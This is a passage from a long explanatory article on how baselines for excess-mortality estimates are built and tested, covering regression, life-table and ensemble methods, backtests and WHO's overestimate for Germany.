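where D(t, Y) is the number of deaths in week t of year Y, α(t) is a separate level for each week, β is the yearly change and ε is the random part. In the invented country, β is 1,000 / 52, or about 19 deaths per week. The expected number for any week of 2020 is then 19 higher than it would have been for the same week of 2019.

If every year has the same 52 weeks, the single slope and the 52 separate slopes give exactly the same expected total for the year, as does a straight line through annual deaths. The two models differ only in how they distribute that total over the weeks. The single slope is safer for judging one wave of the pandemic, as long as the seasonal pattern was stable. It also suits coarse data, which mattered to Karlinsky and Kobak because 53 of their 103 countries reported deaths only by month or quarter.

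Adding the same number of deaths to every week is a simplification, because growth is probably larger in winter, when more people die. Many count models therefore put the trend on the logarithm of deaths, so that every week's deaths grow by the same percentage. This is the usual setup for negative binomial regression, which handles counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. *Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sonora, Mexico, 2015–2022* fits such a regression, with a linear trend and monthly effects, to deaths in 2015–2019. It gives 14,482 excess deaths from March 2020 to July 2022, 30.9% above the expected number. Choosing a constant percentage instead of a constant number makes little difference one year ahead, changing the baseline by about 35 deaths in the invented country.

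### Smooth seasons and Serfling regression

Serfling's 1963 regression replaces the separate weekly levels with a wave:

Expected deaths in week t = a + b × t + c × sin(2πt/52) + d × cos(2πt/52)

The first two terms are a straight line. The sine and cosine together form a wave that repeats every 52 weeks, and c and d determine its height and the week it peaks. If c is 0 and d is 200, for example, expected deaths are 200 above the line at the turn of the year and 200 below it at midsummer. Andrews, Clare and colleagues at the UK Health Security Agency describe a wave of this kind plus a trend as the typical baseline in studies of influenza deaths.

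The wave describes the seasons with two numbers instead of the 52 needed for weekly effects, so it is less sensitive to one unusual week. But it forces the winter peak to have the same shape as the summer trough. In 35 years of daily deaths in Puerto Rico, Acosta and Irizarry (2020), in *A Flexible Statistical Framework for Estimating Excess Mortality*, found that the seasonal pattern was not quite a simple wave. Adding a second wave that repeats twice a year was enough for most of the places they studied.

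Smooth waves also fit poorly when deaths are dated by registration. Offices close over Christmas, so registrations drop even though no fewer people die, then jump in January. Karlinsky and Kobak cite the use of registration dates, as in the United Kingdom, as one reason they did not use waves. Weekly effects can capture the dip if it falls in the same week each year.

### Acosta and Irizarry's quasi-Poisson model

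Acosta and Irizarry wanted a model that could measure both a sudden disaster and the small, lasting increase in deaths that may follow it. They describe expected deaths on day t as

μ(t) = N(t) × exp[α(t) + s(t) + w(t)]

where N(t) is the population, α(t) a slow trend in the death rate, s(t) the season and w(t) the day of the week. With less than seven years of data, the trend is a straight line on the logarithmic scale. Actual deaths then follow a Poisson distribution with mean

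μ(t) × [1 + f(t)] × ε(t)

Here f(t) is the effect of the event, so f(t) = 0.4 means 40% more deaths than expected. The term ε(t) stands for natural fluctuations, which may last several days.

They fit the model in three steps. First, they choose control periods without disasters or outbreaks, set f(t) to zero there, and estimate μ(t) by quasi-Poisson regression, which treats the variance as a multiple of the mean instead of equal to it. If the multiple is 9, the standard deviation for 105,000 expected deaths is about 970 instead of 324. Seven years of daily data give 2,556 points for 13 parameters, so the estimate of μ(t) is precise if the model is right. Second, they use the control periods to measure how far fluctuations on one day carry over to the next. Third, they extend μ(t) into the event and estimate f(t) as a smooth curve.

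Smoothing helps because a small increase that lasts for months may never stand out in any single week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a method that tests each week separately. When Acosta and Irizarry applied it to Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in September 2017, it flagged only four consecutive weeks, with 796 more deaths than expected. On the same data, their estimate of f(t) stayed clearly above zero for 151 days. A fuller version of their model, with separate age groups and better population figures, gave about 3,280 excess deaths.

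The population figures mattered because many people left Puerto Rico after the storm. Acosta and Irizarry tracked this with mobile phone records, since a baseline for the old population would have included deaths among people who were no longer on the island. But people whom the pandemic killed in 2020 belong in the population behind the 2021 baseline, because they would have been alive in 2021 without it. If 10,000 people over 80 were missing from that population, and their yearly death rate would have been 105 per 1,000, the baseline would be 1,050 deaths too low. For this reason, Konstantinoudis and colleagues replaced the actual Italian population count for 1 January 2021 with a linear extrapolation from 2015–2020, a method they concede is rather simplistic.

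The main judgment in Acosta and Irizarry's method is which periods count as normal. They acknowledge that it is not always clear whether a period of higher mortality is natural variation or an event, and that context has to guide the decision. In their results for the United States, the severe influenza season of 2017–18 appears as an event.

### Death rates at each age

None of the baselines above separates ageing from changes in the risk of dying, unless analysts fit them to each age group. Life tables do this in single years of age. A life table lists the probability q(x) that a person of age x dies before the next birthday. De Nicola and Kauermann multiply these probabilities by the number of people of each age and add up the results:

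Expected deaths = sum over ages x of q̃(x) × P(x)

where P(x) is the population aged x on 1 January. They use the adjusted probability

q̃(x) = ½ q(x) + ½ q(x + 1)

because someone who is 80 on 1 January may die at 80 or, after a birthday, at 81. If q(80) is 5.0% and q(81) is 5.6%, the adjusted value is 5.3%, and 100,000 people of that age would have 5,300 expected deaths.

De Nicola and Kauermann argue for using single years of age because broad age groups hide ageing within the group. In many European countries, the group aged 15 to 64 contains far more people near 64 than near 15, and this imbalance is growing. The group's death rate can therefore rise even if the risk at each age stays the same. A life table also accounts for the young immigrants in the invented country, because each one adds only the small risk of death of a person in their twenties.

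The method holds risks at their 2015–2019 average, so by 2020 they are about three years out of date, as is the average count. If death rates at every age were falling by 1% a year, the baseline would be about 3% too high.

The Lee-Carter model, which Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992, lets rates at each age keep changing. Its standard form is

log m(x, t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t)

where m(x, t) is the death rate at age x in year t and a(x) is the average logarithm of that rate. The index k(t) describes the overall level of mortality in year t, and b(x) determines how strongly rates at age x move with it. Suppose the death rate at age 82 is 60 per 1,000 in 2019, b(82) is 0.01 and k falls by 1.5 in a year. The rate then falls by about 1.5%, to 59.1 per 1,000.

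To project death rates, demographers only have to forecast k. They usually treat it as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value is the previous year's value plus a constant step and a random step. The expected path therefore starts at the last observed value. If mild influenza left 2019 mortality 2% below its trend, the baseline for 2020 would be about 2% too low, or 2,100 deaths out of 105,000. A line fitted to all the earlier years would be less sensitive to 2019, unless it was fitted to only a few years.

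*Effects of covid-19 pandemic on life expectancy and premature mortality in 2020*, a study of 37 countries, used a Lee-Carter forecast. Vanella and colleagues adapted the approach to weekly deaths in 19 countries. They criticise baselines built on a few recent years for missing the long decline in mortality. They also object to analysing each group or country separately, because mortality moves together across them and ignoring this gives misleading prediction intervals. However, a long series is useful only if the old trend still applies. For example, the large gains from better treatment of heart disease, which began around the 1970s in Europe, may not continue at the same pace.

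### Using the months just before the outbreak

Most of these methods compare 2020 with earlier years and ignore the weeks immediately before the pandemic. Rizzi and Vaupel (2021), in *Short-term forecasts of expected deaths*, instead compare two parts of the same year. Their year runs from July to June, so that a whole winter falls within it. For the first wave, the earlier part ended in week 10 of 2020, just before the first COVID-19 deaths in Denmark and Sweden, and the later part ran from week 11 to week 26. The method is

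Expected later deaths = average later/earlier ratio × deaths in the earlier part

If the average ratio is 0.44 and 72,000 people die in the earlier part, the baseline for the later part is 31,680 deaths. Population growth and ageing raise deaths in both parts of the year, so they change the ratio little and need no separate adjustment. In 12 years of data from Denmark, Sweden, France and Spain, the average ratios by age and sex ranged from 0.39 to 0.47, and three quarters of them were 0.43 or 0.44.

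For Denmark, Rizzi and Vaupel estimated 16,146 expected deaths in weeks 11 to 26 of 2020. Denmark recorded 16,663, an excess of 517 and a P-score of 3.2%. Sweden recorded 32,172 deaths against 25,927 expected, an excess of 6,245 and a P-score of 24.1%. To get prediction intervals, Rizzi and Vaupel repeatedly drew one of the 12 past ratios at random, calculated the baseline from it and added Poisson variation. The 95% intervals for the excess were −699 to 1,708 in Denmark and 4,442 to 7,980 in Sweden. The ratios come from only 12 years, so these intervals can't account for a spring much more unusual than any since 2008.

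The method assumes that a mild winter leads to a mild spring. Rizzi and Vaupel suggest that influenza or weather may link the two, but call for more research into why the ratios are so stable. Mortality displacement would have the opposite effect, making spring deadlier after a mild winter. The stable ratios suggest that this effect was weak in past years, though few of those years probably had a winter as mild as that of 2019–20. The method also works only for the first wave, because by July 2020 there was no longer an earlier part free of the pandemic.

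Kontis, Bennett and colleagues (2021), in *Lessons learned and lessons missed*, also use the preceding weeks, but allow their influence to fade. Their baseline combines 16 models of weekly death rates:

log(death rate) = constant + holidays + linear trend + season + carry-over from recent weeks + optional terms + random variation

The carry-over is an autoregressive term, which makes deviations from the usual pattern fade gradually. If 80% of a deviation carried over each week, then after a week with death rates 5% below normal, the expected rate would be 4% below normal the next week, 3.2% below the week after, and only 0.5% below after ten weeks. A mild influenza season in February 2020 would therefore lower the baseline for March but barely affect the baseline for the following winter.

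The models differ in three ways. The carry-over uses the previous one, two, four or eight weeks. A model may also include a term that links each month to the same month a year earlier, a term for unusually warm or cold weather, both or neither. This gives 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. For the pandemic year, Kontis and colleagues used each country's actual temperatures.

All 16 models are Bayesian, so each produces a probability distribution for expected deaths. Kontis and colleagues took 2,000 random draws from every model and pooled the 32,000 values. The middle 95% of the pool forms the published range, which is wider when the models disagree. Every model gets equal weight, however well it fits.

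For the United States, this method gave 623,100 excess deaths between mid-February 2020 and mid-February 2021, with a range of 521,200 to 750,700. Acosta and Irizarry's estimate up to 30 January 2021 was similar, at 604,400, but with a range of only 599,000 to 609,700. The first range is about 21 times as wide, probably largely because of the carry-over and disagreement among the 16 models. It is also more believable, because Acosta and Irizarry treated the US weeks as independent, although they had shown with daily data from Puerto Rico that this makes standard errors too small.

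Even so, it doesn't cover every way the baseline could be wrong. All 16 models include a straight-line trend in the logarithm of the death rate. If that trend was about to change, they would all be wrong in the same direction, and pooling them would not reveal the error.

### Should the baseline include ordinary influenza?

Almost all of the baselines so far include an average amount of influenza. Gill and colleagues distinguish two meanings of excess mortality, the older of which compares deaths with those in years of particularly low mortality. Most ordinary years have an excess over a baseline built on low-mortality periods, whereas positive and negative excesses cancel out over time if the baseline correctly represents average years.

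One of Németh and colleagues' options follows the older meaning by averaging the lowest quarter of past values for each week, which means the two lowest when the reference period is five years. This keeps most influenza outbreaks and heat waves out of the baseline. But where deaths are rising, the lowest values tend to come from the earliest years, so the baseline is also out of date.

A more common approach is to leave out the seasons in which epidemics and extreme weather usually occur. Nielsen and colleagues describe Serfling's regression as fitted to periods with little or no influenza. According to EuroMOMO's *Methods*, the network likewise uses only 18 weeks of the year (weeks 16 to 25 in spring and 37 to 44 in autumn). For each age group, it fits a separate Poisson model, corrected for overdispersion, with a linear trend and in some cases a single sine wave.

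This calculation uses no data from winter weeks. The January baseline is the January value of a curve fitted to spring and autumn deaths. The curve can include a gentle seasonal rise but not the sharp peak of an influenza epidemic, so the baseline represents a very mild winter. EuroMOMO's *Frequently asked questions about mortality monitoring* defines expected mortality as the deaths to expect without serious epidemics or other health threats, and explains that many winters will therefore show increased mortality.

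Leaving average influenza deaths out of the baseline suits EuroMOMO's purpose of detecting unusual mortality quickly, because including them would hide the start of an ordinary epidemic. To avoid false alarms, the network normally reports an increase only when deaths are at least two standard deviations above the baseline for three weeks in a row.

If influenza and other winter epidemics usually cause 4,000 of the 105,000 deaths expected in the invented country, a baseline like EuroMOMO's would be about 101,000, so even an ordinary year would show an excess of 4,000. It would be a mistake to add up such excesses over a whole year and call the total the pandemic's effect, unless the aim is to compare the year with one that had hardly any winter epidemics.

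EuroMOMO's current baseline no longer estimates how many deaths would have occurred without the pandemic. The network leaves out data from 2020 to 2022 but has used data from spring 2023 onwards. EuroMOMO's *Bulletin, Week 47, 2026* explains that some of the data are up to eight years old, and that the baseline will mix years from before and after the pandemic until 2028. If COVID-19 permanently raised mortality in the spring and autumn weeks, that increase is becoming part of the expected number of deaths.

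The journal *eLife* published a dispute about influenza in the baseline alongside Karlinsky and Kobak's paper. The paper's reviewers, the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch, Lone Simonsen and Ayesha Mahmud, objected in a joint letter that the baseline included deaths from influenza and other respiratory viruses, which had largely stopped circulating. They wrote that this made the expected number of deaths too high, resulting in "a meaningful underestimation of the true COVID-19 excess mortality". They asked for a discussion of the problem and suggested that others could use WHO's influenza data to remove these deaths from the baseline.

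Karlinsky and Kobak replied that their data were too coarse for this in many countries. They defended their definition by arguing that an excess of zero, which their method would give, would be sensible if COVID-19 had merely replaced seasonal influenza and killed the same number of people. They kept the baseline but added an explanation that it represents a world without COVID-19 and with the usual influenza. They also noted that another international study had used a baseline that gave less weight to past influenza outbreaks, which explained some of the differences in results.

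The reviewers were right if the goal is to estimate how many people COVID-19 killed. But another part of their letter supports Karlinsky and Kobak's definition. It describes observed deaths as expected deaths, minus deaths the pandemic prevented, plus deaths it caused directly or indirectly, plus the effects of unrelated events and chance. The reviewers gave reduced influenza as an example of prevented deaths. Those deaths can be subtracted from the expected number only if the expected number included them.

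Removing influenza from the baseline is also an imperfect way to count COVID-19 deaths, because it works only while influenza is absent. Once influenza returns, the excess includes deaths from both diseases, and the baseline can't be used to separate them.

The choice matters most where the pandemic killed few people. If only 103,000 people had died in the invented country in 2020, that would be 2,000 fewer deaths than expected under the baseline with ordinary influenza, but 2,000 more than expected under the baseline without it.

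## Tests on years before the pandemic

The baselines described so far can differ by several percent for the same country and year. The closest thing to a check on them is a backtest, a test on years before the pandemic. *Optimal Ensemble Construction for Multi-Study Prediction* (2021) gives a rationale it describes as heuristic: a model that predicts past years accurately should also predict the counterfactual year well.

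### How a backtest works

The analyst picks a past year, hides its deaths and all later data, fits the model to the years before, and compares the prediction with the recorded deaths. Repeating this for several years gives a series of errors:

Error = 100 × (predicted deaths − recorded deaths) / recorded deaths

The average of these errors is the bias. The mean absolute error ignores the signs and shows how far off the predictions typically are. The root mean squared error is the square root of the average squared error, so large misses count for more. A model can have a lower root mean squared error than another and still be more biased, like method B in the earlier example with 30 countries. Analysts can also check coverage, the share of recorded counts that fall inside the model's 95% prediction intervals.

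Some studies leave out one year at a time and fit the model to the years before and after it. Konstantinoudis and colleagues did this for weekly deaths in small Italian regions. Their 95% intervals contained between 92% and 96% of the recorded counts, depending on age and sex. The correlation between predicted and recorded deaths was 0.95 for women over 80 but only 0.39 for women under 40, who die so rarely that their weekly numbers vary mostly by chance. *Variation in excess all-cause mortality by age, sex, and province*, also about Italy, held out March to December of each year from 2015 to 2019 in turn. Its model had about a third of the squared error that came from simply averaging the other years' death rates.

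Leaving out single years is a weak test of how a baseline handles trends. In the invented country where deaths rise steadily from 100,000 in 2015 to 104,000 in 2019, the average of the other four years is 2,500 too high for 2015, 1,250 too high for 2016, exactly right for 2017, 1,250 too low for 2018 and 2,500 too low for 2019. These errors cancel, so the average seems unbiased. But if the trend continues, the five-year average is 3,000 too low as a projection for 2020. Only a test that predicts later years from earlier ones would reveal this bias.

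### Nine models in 20 European countries

One forward test compared nine baselines using weekly deaths by age and sex in 20 European countries. Two were five-year averages, one of death counts and one of death rates. Three were Serfling regressions: one that adjusts for population, one that does not, and one that imitates EuroMOMO by using only spring and autumn weeks. Two were generalised additive models, which replace Serfling's wave with a smooth seasonal curve. The last two were Bayesian models with a carry-over between weeks, similar to those of Kontis and colleagues. Only one of the two additive models and one of the two Bayesian models included temperature.

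Each country had five training series, one starting each summer from 2007 to 2011. Each series covered seven full seasonal cycles and ended in late February (week 8). Each model then predicted deaths for the next 45 weeks, as an analyst estimating expected deaths for 2020 would have had to do just before the outbreak.

The mean absolute error for total deaths over the 45 weeks, which the study treats as annual deaths, ranged from 1.9% to 3.4% depending on the model. For single weeks, it ranged from 4.2% to 5.9%. Weekly errors are larger because some random ups and downs cancel out over a longer period.

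The average death rate, which ignores the fall in death rates over time, predicted too many deaths by the widest margin, which makes the excess too low. The Bayesian models also predicted too many, but by less. The average count and the EuroMOMO-style regression predicted too few, which makes the excess too high.

The average count was less biased than the average rate, although it adjusts for less. It accounts for neither ageing nor falling death rates, and the resulting errors partly cancel.

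The average count also looked more accurate in national totals because errors for different age groups offset each other. Its absolute error for annual deaths was among the lower ones, but its estimates tended to be too low for people aged 85 and over and too high for those under 65. Its errors within separate age and sex groups were comparatively large. A baseline can therefore be accurate for a country's total but wrong for its oldest residents, who made up much of the pandemic's death toll.

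The two least biased models were the Serfling regression that adjusts for population and the additive model without temperature. Both include a time trend. In half of the countries, their average error for annual deaths was between −1% and 0.2%, and their bias stayed low within age and sex groups. Removing the population adjustment made the Serfling regression worse. Adding temperature to a model did not reduce its bias.

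The direction of each bias matches the excess estimates for 2020. The average rate gave the lowest P-score in 18 of the 20 countries, and either the average count or the EuroMOMO-style regression gave the highest in 13. The nine estimates for a country typically spanned about 5 percentage points. For Slovak men aged 85 and over, the estimated excess ranged from 4% to 15%.

Poland, Spain, Belgium, Slovenia and the Czech Republic had the five highest P-scores under every model, with either Poland or Spain first. Finland, Latvia, Denmark and Norway always had the four lowest, and whether those four had a clear excess at all depended on the model. In the middle of the ranking, countries such as Sweden, Hungary, Austria and Portugal moved by more than five places between models.

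Much of this disagreement comes from baselines that did badly in the test. In half of the countries, the average rate gave 3.1% to 5.1% more expected deaths than the average count. The additive models and the population-adjusted Serfling regression ranked the countries in nearly the same order. An analyst could therefore justify narrowing the range of estimates by dropping the most biased models.

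### The winter peak

The 45 predicted weeks stop at the end of December, so the test leaves out January and most of February, when influenza often peaks. That period suits an estimate for 2020, but the test provides little evidence of how accurate a baseline would be for the following winter.

Kandula, de Blasio and LeBlanc (2025), in *Real-time monitoring of excess mortality under a new endemic regime*, tested two models on data from 19 European countries: an additive model adapted from WHO's and a Serfling regression whose trend can change direction. For each year from 2010 to 2018, they fitted both models to the previous ten years and predicted the next 52 weeks. The additive model did better overall, but both tended to predict too many deaths around the turn of the year, when their intervals also missed more of the recorded counts. One possible reason is that a few severe influenza seasons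 raise the average number of winter deaths above the number in most winters.

Kontis and colleagues also included a full winter when they tested their combination of 16 models. They withheld the 52 weeks from mid-February of 2017, 2018 and 2019 in turn and predicted deaths in those weeks from the preceding data. The average errors across countries were 1.8%, 0.5% and 2.2%. They describe these results as unbiased, but all three errors have the same sign, so a small bias is at least as plausible. A bias of that size matters little for the United States or Poland, where they estimate that deaths rose by more than 20%. It could account for the whole increase in Norway and South Korea, where their central estimates were below 2%.

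The intervals did well, containing between 94% and 98% of the withheld counts. The mean absolute error was 8.0% to 8.7%, higher than the weekly errors in the nine-model test. The errors in the two tests are hard to compare because Kontis and colleagues included very small countries, such as Iceland and Malta, where weekly deaths vary a lot by chance.

The method could not be tested in seven of the 40 countries, including the two most populous, the United States and Germany, because their data series were too short. The US estimate therefore relies on a method that had worked in other countries.

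Kontis and colleagues also used the test to give more weight to models with smaller errors. This changed the weekly excess by at most 2.4% in any country and by 0.1% on average. The 16 models share most of their structure, so they probably made much the same errors.

### A closer fit and a better prediction

A model can follow past deaths closely without predicting the next year well. Leger, Rizzi and Basellini (2025) examined this in *Modelling and short-term forecasting of seasonal mortality* with three Serfling-Poisson models, which are Serfling regressions for counts. The first has a straight-line trend on the logarithmic scale and a fixed seasonal wave. The second replaces the line with a smooth curve built from splines. The third also lets the size and timing of the seasonal wave change over the years.

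They fitted the models to monthly death rates in 25 European countries, using moving windows of five and ten years from series that go back to 1995, and then predicted the year after each window. They compared how well the models described the data using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises complexity.

| Model | Countries where it fitted best (5 / 10 years) | Countries where it predicted best (5 / 10 years) | Average prediction error (5 / 10 years) |
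|---|---|---|---|
| Straight trend, fixed season | 4 / 4 | 18 / 9 | 4.8% / 4.6% |
| Smooth trend, fixed season | 1 / 0 | 6 / 13 | 4.9% / 4.5% |
| Smooth trend, changing season | 20 / 21 | 1 / 3 | 4.9% / 4.5% |

The most flexible model fitted best in at least 20 countries but predicted best in only one country with five-year windows and three with ten-year windows. Leger and colleagues suggest that it overfits, meaning that it fits the peculiarities of particular winters as if they were lasting changes. With five years of data, the straight line predicted best in most countries. With ten years, there was enough data for the smooth trend to capture real changes in direction, and it predicted best in more countries than any other model.

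However, counting winners exaggerates the differences. The last column averages the mean absolute errors that Leger and colleagues report for each country, and the models' averages differ by only about 0.1 percentage points. The longer window lowered the error by 0.2 to 0.4 points, though the two window lengths do not cover exactly the same test years. The models differed more in individual countries. In Lithuania, with ten-year windows, the error was 6.2% for the straight trend and 5.2% for both smooth trends. In Italy, the straight trend did better, with an error of 4.9% against 5.3% and 5.4%.

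The smooth models also had a slight advantage because Leger and colleagues used the same kind of one-year-ahead test to choose how the curves should continue beyond the data. A fully separate test would set some years aside until all such choices were final.

### Choosing a model on a single year

In *Statistical vs. Deep Learning Models for Estimating Substance Overdose Excess Mortality*, Krishna, Charpignon and Majumder (2025) chose among five baseline models for US overdose deaths by how well each predicted deaths in 2019. One was SARIMA, a statistical model that predicts each month from earlier months and from the same season in earlier years. The other four were neural networks: an LSTM, which processes the series month by month and carries information forward; two versions of Seq2Seq; and a Transformer, which can draw on all the months in its input at once.

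The researchers trained the models on monthly deaths from 2015 to 2018 and used those from 2019 to choose each model's settings. They then retrained the chosen versions on all five years and projected deaths to the end of 2023.

| Model | Mean absolute error in 2019 | Coverage in 2019 | Excess deaths, 2020–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARIMA | 4.8% | 54% | 103,000 |
| LSTM | 4.0% | 97% | 74,000 |
| Seq2Seq | 3.0% | 77% | about 120,000 |
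| Seq2Seq with attention | 3.3% | 89% | about 116,000 |
| Transformer | 4.6% | 90% | up to 143,000 |

Each of the two Seq2Seq totals is the average monthly gap between recorded and projected deaths, multiplied by 48 months. Errors in 2019 differed by less than two percentage points, but the highest estimate of excess deaths was almost twice the lowest.

Krishna and colleagues prefer the LSTM and write that it had the lowest error in 2019. But in their own results, both Seq2Seq models had lower errors, and these models' estimates of the excess are more than 50% higher than the LSTM's. The LSTM did have the best coverage, but the researchers set the width of the neural networks' intervals from the errors in 2019, so good coverage in that year is weak evidence.

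Krishna and colleagues also favour the LSTM because its projection was closer to the deaths recorded from 2020 to 2023, with an average distance of 17% against 24% for SARIMA. That is a way to judge a forecast, but it does not work for a baseline. The average gap between the LSTM's projection and recorded deaths was about 1,540 a month, which over 48 months adds up to the 74,000 excess deaths in the table. Since this gap is the estimate of excess deaths, choosing the model with the smallest gap means choosing the lowest estimate. They acknowledge that accuracy is undefined for a counterfactual, but still treat the smaller distance as a sign of a more plausible projection.

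The choice of training years also mattered. When the researchers trained the models on 2010–2017 and used 2018 to choose the settings, SARIMA's average monthly gap fell from about 2,150 deaths to 1,520, slightly below the LSTM's. The two SARIMA figures are not fully comparable because the second includes 2019, but the ranking of the models depends on more than their design.

### Pandemic deaths in the baseline

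A low error is also misleading if the model has used data from the pandemic. Ceccarelli, Dorrucci and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing COVID-19-Related Excess Mortality Using Multiple Approaches*, compared three models for Italy. One is a regression with seasonal waves, fitted only to deaths before 2020. Another takes average deaths in 2015–2019 as the expected number, and fits a smooth curve to that average together with the deaths of 2020 and 2021. They tested these two models on 2011–2019, leaving out one year at a time.

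The second model had the lower root mean squared error, 653.5 against 804.5. Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute this largely to its use of deaths from 2020 and 2021 in estimating the baseline. How those deaths affected the test is unclear, because their description of the test mentions only the years up to 2019. If their explanation is right, the lower error is no reason to prefer the second model. A baseline fitted to pandemic deaths matches the data better when it counts more of the excess deaths as expected, and one that matched every recorded count would show no excess at all.

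In this case the practical effect was small. The first model gave 99,968 excess deaths for 2020 and the second gave 100,530, almost identical to the official Italian figure. But the second model, which had the lower error, was less stable. When Ceccarelli and colleagues extended the reference period back to 2011, its estimate rose considerably, while the first model's hardly changed.

The third model estimated a clearly different number of excess deaths in 2020, 116,431. It estimates the baseline and the extra risk of death during the pandemic together, using data through the end of 2021. Because of this, Ceccarelli and colleagues could not test it on earlier years, so the backtest does not help decide between 100,000 and 116,000.

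### Few years and shared winters

A backtest over five years measures bias only roughly. If a model's yearly errors have a standard deviation of 1.5%, in line with the ordinary variation that Gill and colleagues found, the average of five independent errors has a standard error of 1.5% / √5, or about 0.7%. A measured bias of 1% could easily be due to chance, and a model with no measured bias could still have a true bias of 1%. For a country with an excess of 2%, a bias of that size would be half the estimate.

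Adding countries helps only a little, because countries share influenza seasons. With the correlation of 0.3 assumed in the earlier example, 20 countries would provide roughly as much information about a shared bias as three independent ones. The 100 combinations of country and year in the nine-model test would then be equivalent to roughly 15 independent ones.

Most of these tests also cover projections of no more than a year. The five-year average in the invented country is 3,000 deaths too low for 2020 but 6,000 too low for 2023, so a correction based on one-year tests would remove only half of the later error. Analysts can test longer projections, for example by predicting 2019 from data up to 2015, but a 20-year series contains few non-overlapping four-year periods. Leger and colleagues advise using their smooth models to project one to three years ahead, because the prediction intervals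 widen quickly.

No backtest can test the assumption that the earlier pattern would have continued, which Krishna and colleagues call "inherently untestable". In their study of overdose deaths, new drugs or policy changes might have changed the number of deaths even without a pandemic.

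## Tests on simulated deaths, and the WHO error for Germany

Few real years are available for a backtest, and each had its own influenza season. In a simulation, the analyst writes a rule for how many people die each week without a pandemic, and a computer randomly generates decades of deaths from it. The analyst applies a baseline method to the simulated deaths up to 2019 to project the following years, then compares the projection with the deaths the rule generated for those years. Y(0), the number of deaths without the pandemic, is therefore known in the simulation, whereas it can't be observed for the real pandemic years.

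The analyst can repeat the simulation as often as they like. In the earlier example, a five-year backtest measured a method's bias with a standard error of 0.7%, but 1,000 simulated years would reduce that to 0.05%. The analyst can also change one feature, such as the shape of the trend, and keep everything else the same, which helps to explain why a method failed. WHO's first estimate for Germany, probably the best-known failure of a COVID-19 baseline, led to a study of this kind.

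### WHO's model for expected deaths

Knutson and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of the 100 countries that had monthly death counts from before the pandemic. Deaths in month t follow a negative binomial distribution with mean μ(t) and

variance = μ(t) × [1 + μ(t)/φ]

where a smaller φ means more variation. With 8,750 expected deaths in a month and a φ of 1,000, for example, the standard deviation is 292, compared with 94 under a Poisson distribution. The mean has two parts:

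log μ(t) = f(year) + g(month)

The seasonal part g is a cyclic cubic spline, a smooth curve over the 12 months that joins December to January without a jump. The trend f is a thin-plate spline, a smooth curve through the yearly levels. The reference period was usually 2015 to 2019, which left only five levels to determine f. Algeria, Iraq and Sri Lanka had less than three years of data, so Knutson and colleagues used a straight line for f in those countries.

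A spline of this kind is a compromise between following the data and staying smooth. In simplified form, the software looks for the curve that minimises

sum of squared distances from the data + λ × total curvature

If λ is very large, the penalty for bending makes the curve a straight line, and if λ is zero, the curve passes through every point. Knutson and colleagues used the software's default settings to set the smoothness from the data. Beyond the last data point, there are no data to bend the curve, so it continues as a straight line with the slope it had at the end, as Ferenci (2023) points out in *Comparing methods to predict baseline mortality for excess mortality calculations*.

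### How one low year bends the curve

In the invented country, deaths rise by 1,000 a year from 100,000 in 2015. If mild influenza lowered the 2019 figure from 104,000 to 102,000, the counts for 2015 to 2019 would be 100,000, 101,000, 102,000, 103,000 and 102,000. Without a pandemic, deaths would have returned to the earlier trend, with 105,000 in 2020 and 106,000 in 2021.

A straight line through these counts still rises, by 600 a year. A curve through all five points has to change from rising to falling between 2018 and 2019. It turns gradually, so its fall is still getting steeper when it reaches 2019. By then it is falling by about 1,540 a year, more than the drop of 1,000 in the data, and it keeps that slope through 2020 and 2021.

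| Baseline | Expected deaths in 2020 | Expected deaths in 2021 | Shortfall over both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (very large λ) | 103,400 | 104,000 | 3,600 |
| Spline with λ = 0.5 | 102,150 | 101,930 | 6,920 |
| Spline through every point (λ = 0) | 100,460 | 98,930 | 11,610 |

All three baselines are below the true path because 2019 was unusual. The gap grows by only 400 deaths a year for the straight line, but by 2,540 for the spline through every point.

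Letting the software choose λ does not reliably prevent this. The model treats the random variation in different months as independent, although a mild influenza season lowers deaths in several months at once. Those months can then count as separate evidence that the trend has turned, so the fitted curve is likely to bend too much.

### The estimates for Germany and Sweden

On 5 May 2022, WHO published an estimate of 195,000 excess deaths in Germany for 2020 and 2021, with a 95% range of 161,000 to 229,000. Karlinsky and Kobak's dataset had about 85,000 for the same two years. Jon Wakefield, the University of Washington statistician who led the modelling, said, "Almost straight away, we realized there was a problem," according to the university.

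*The WHO estimates of excess mortality associated with the COVID-19 pandemic* (Msemburi, Karlinsky and colleagues, 2022) traces the error to both the data preparation and the model. WHO checks whether countries register all their deaths and scales up counts that look incomplete. It had scaled up Germany's deaths for 2016 to 2018, although German registration is excellent. This made 2019 look like a dip, and the spline followed it down.

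To correct this, Msemburi and colleagues went back to the unadjusted counts and replaced the spline with a straight line on the logarithmic scale. This lowered the estimate by 37%, to 122,000 excess deaths (range 101,000 to 143,000), and moved Germany's excess death rate from above those of the United Kingdom and Spain to below them.

For Sweden, by contrast, WHO's estimate of excess deaths was too low. WHO had scaled up the count for 2019, which was lower than in recent years, and applied the same factor to 2020 and 2021. Raising the last of the five points tilts a spline upward, and this evidently raised expected deaths by more than the scaling raised observed deaths. With unadjusted counts and a straight line, the estimate rose by 19%, from 11,300 to 13,400. The two corrections did not substantially change the totals for Europe or the world.

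The first range for Germany lies entirely above the corrected one because it did not account for errors in the model or the data. Knutson and colleagues had also tried adding the random variation of individual months to the ranges, but this made little difference. The model treats the months as independent, so their deviations largely cancel over two years.

Researchers disagree about how much of the error the spline caused. Msemburi and colleagues found that with unadjusted data, the spline and the straight line gave similar estimates for both countries, which suggests that the scaling caused most of the error. However, when Ferenci fitted a spline to unadjusted German deaths for 2015 to 2019, it still turned downward. One reason may be that Ferenci's years consist of whole weeks, and 2015 had 53 of them, which raises the first point and makes the series more uneven. WHO's monthly data did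 not have this problem. Jonas Schöley, a demographer who had criticised the German figure in May, attributes the error to both faults in Science Media Center's *Global excess mortality due to COVID-19* (2022), a collection of expert comments for journalists. He explains that the model was sometimes guided too strongly by 2019 instead of by the medium-term trend. This seems the best explanation, since the scaling created a dip and the spline was sensitive enough to follow it.

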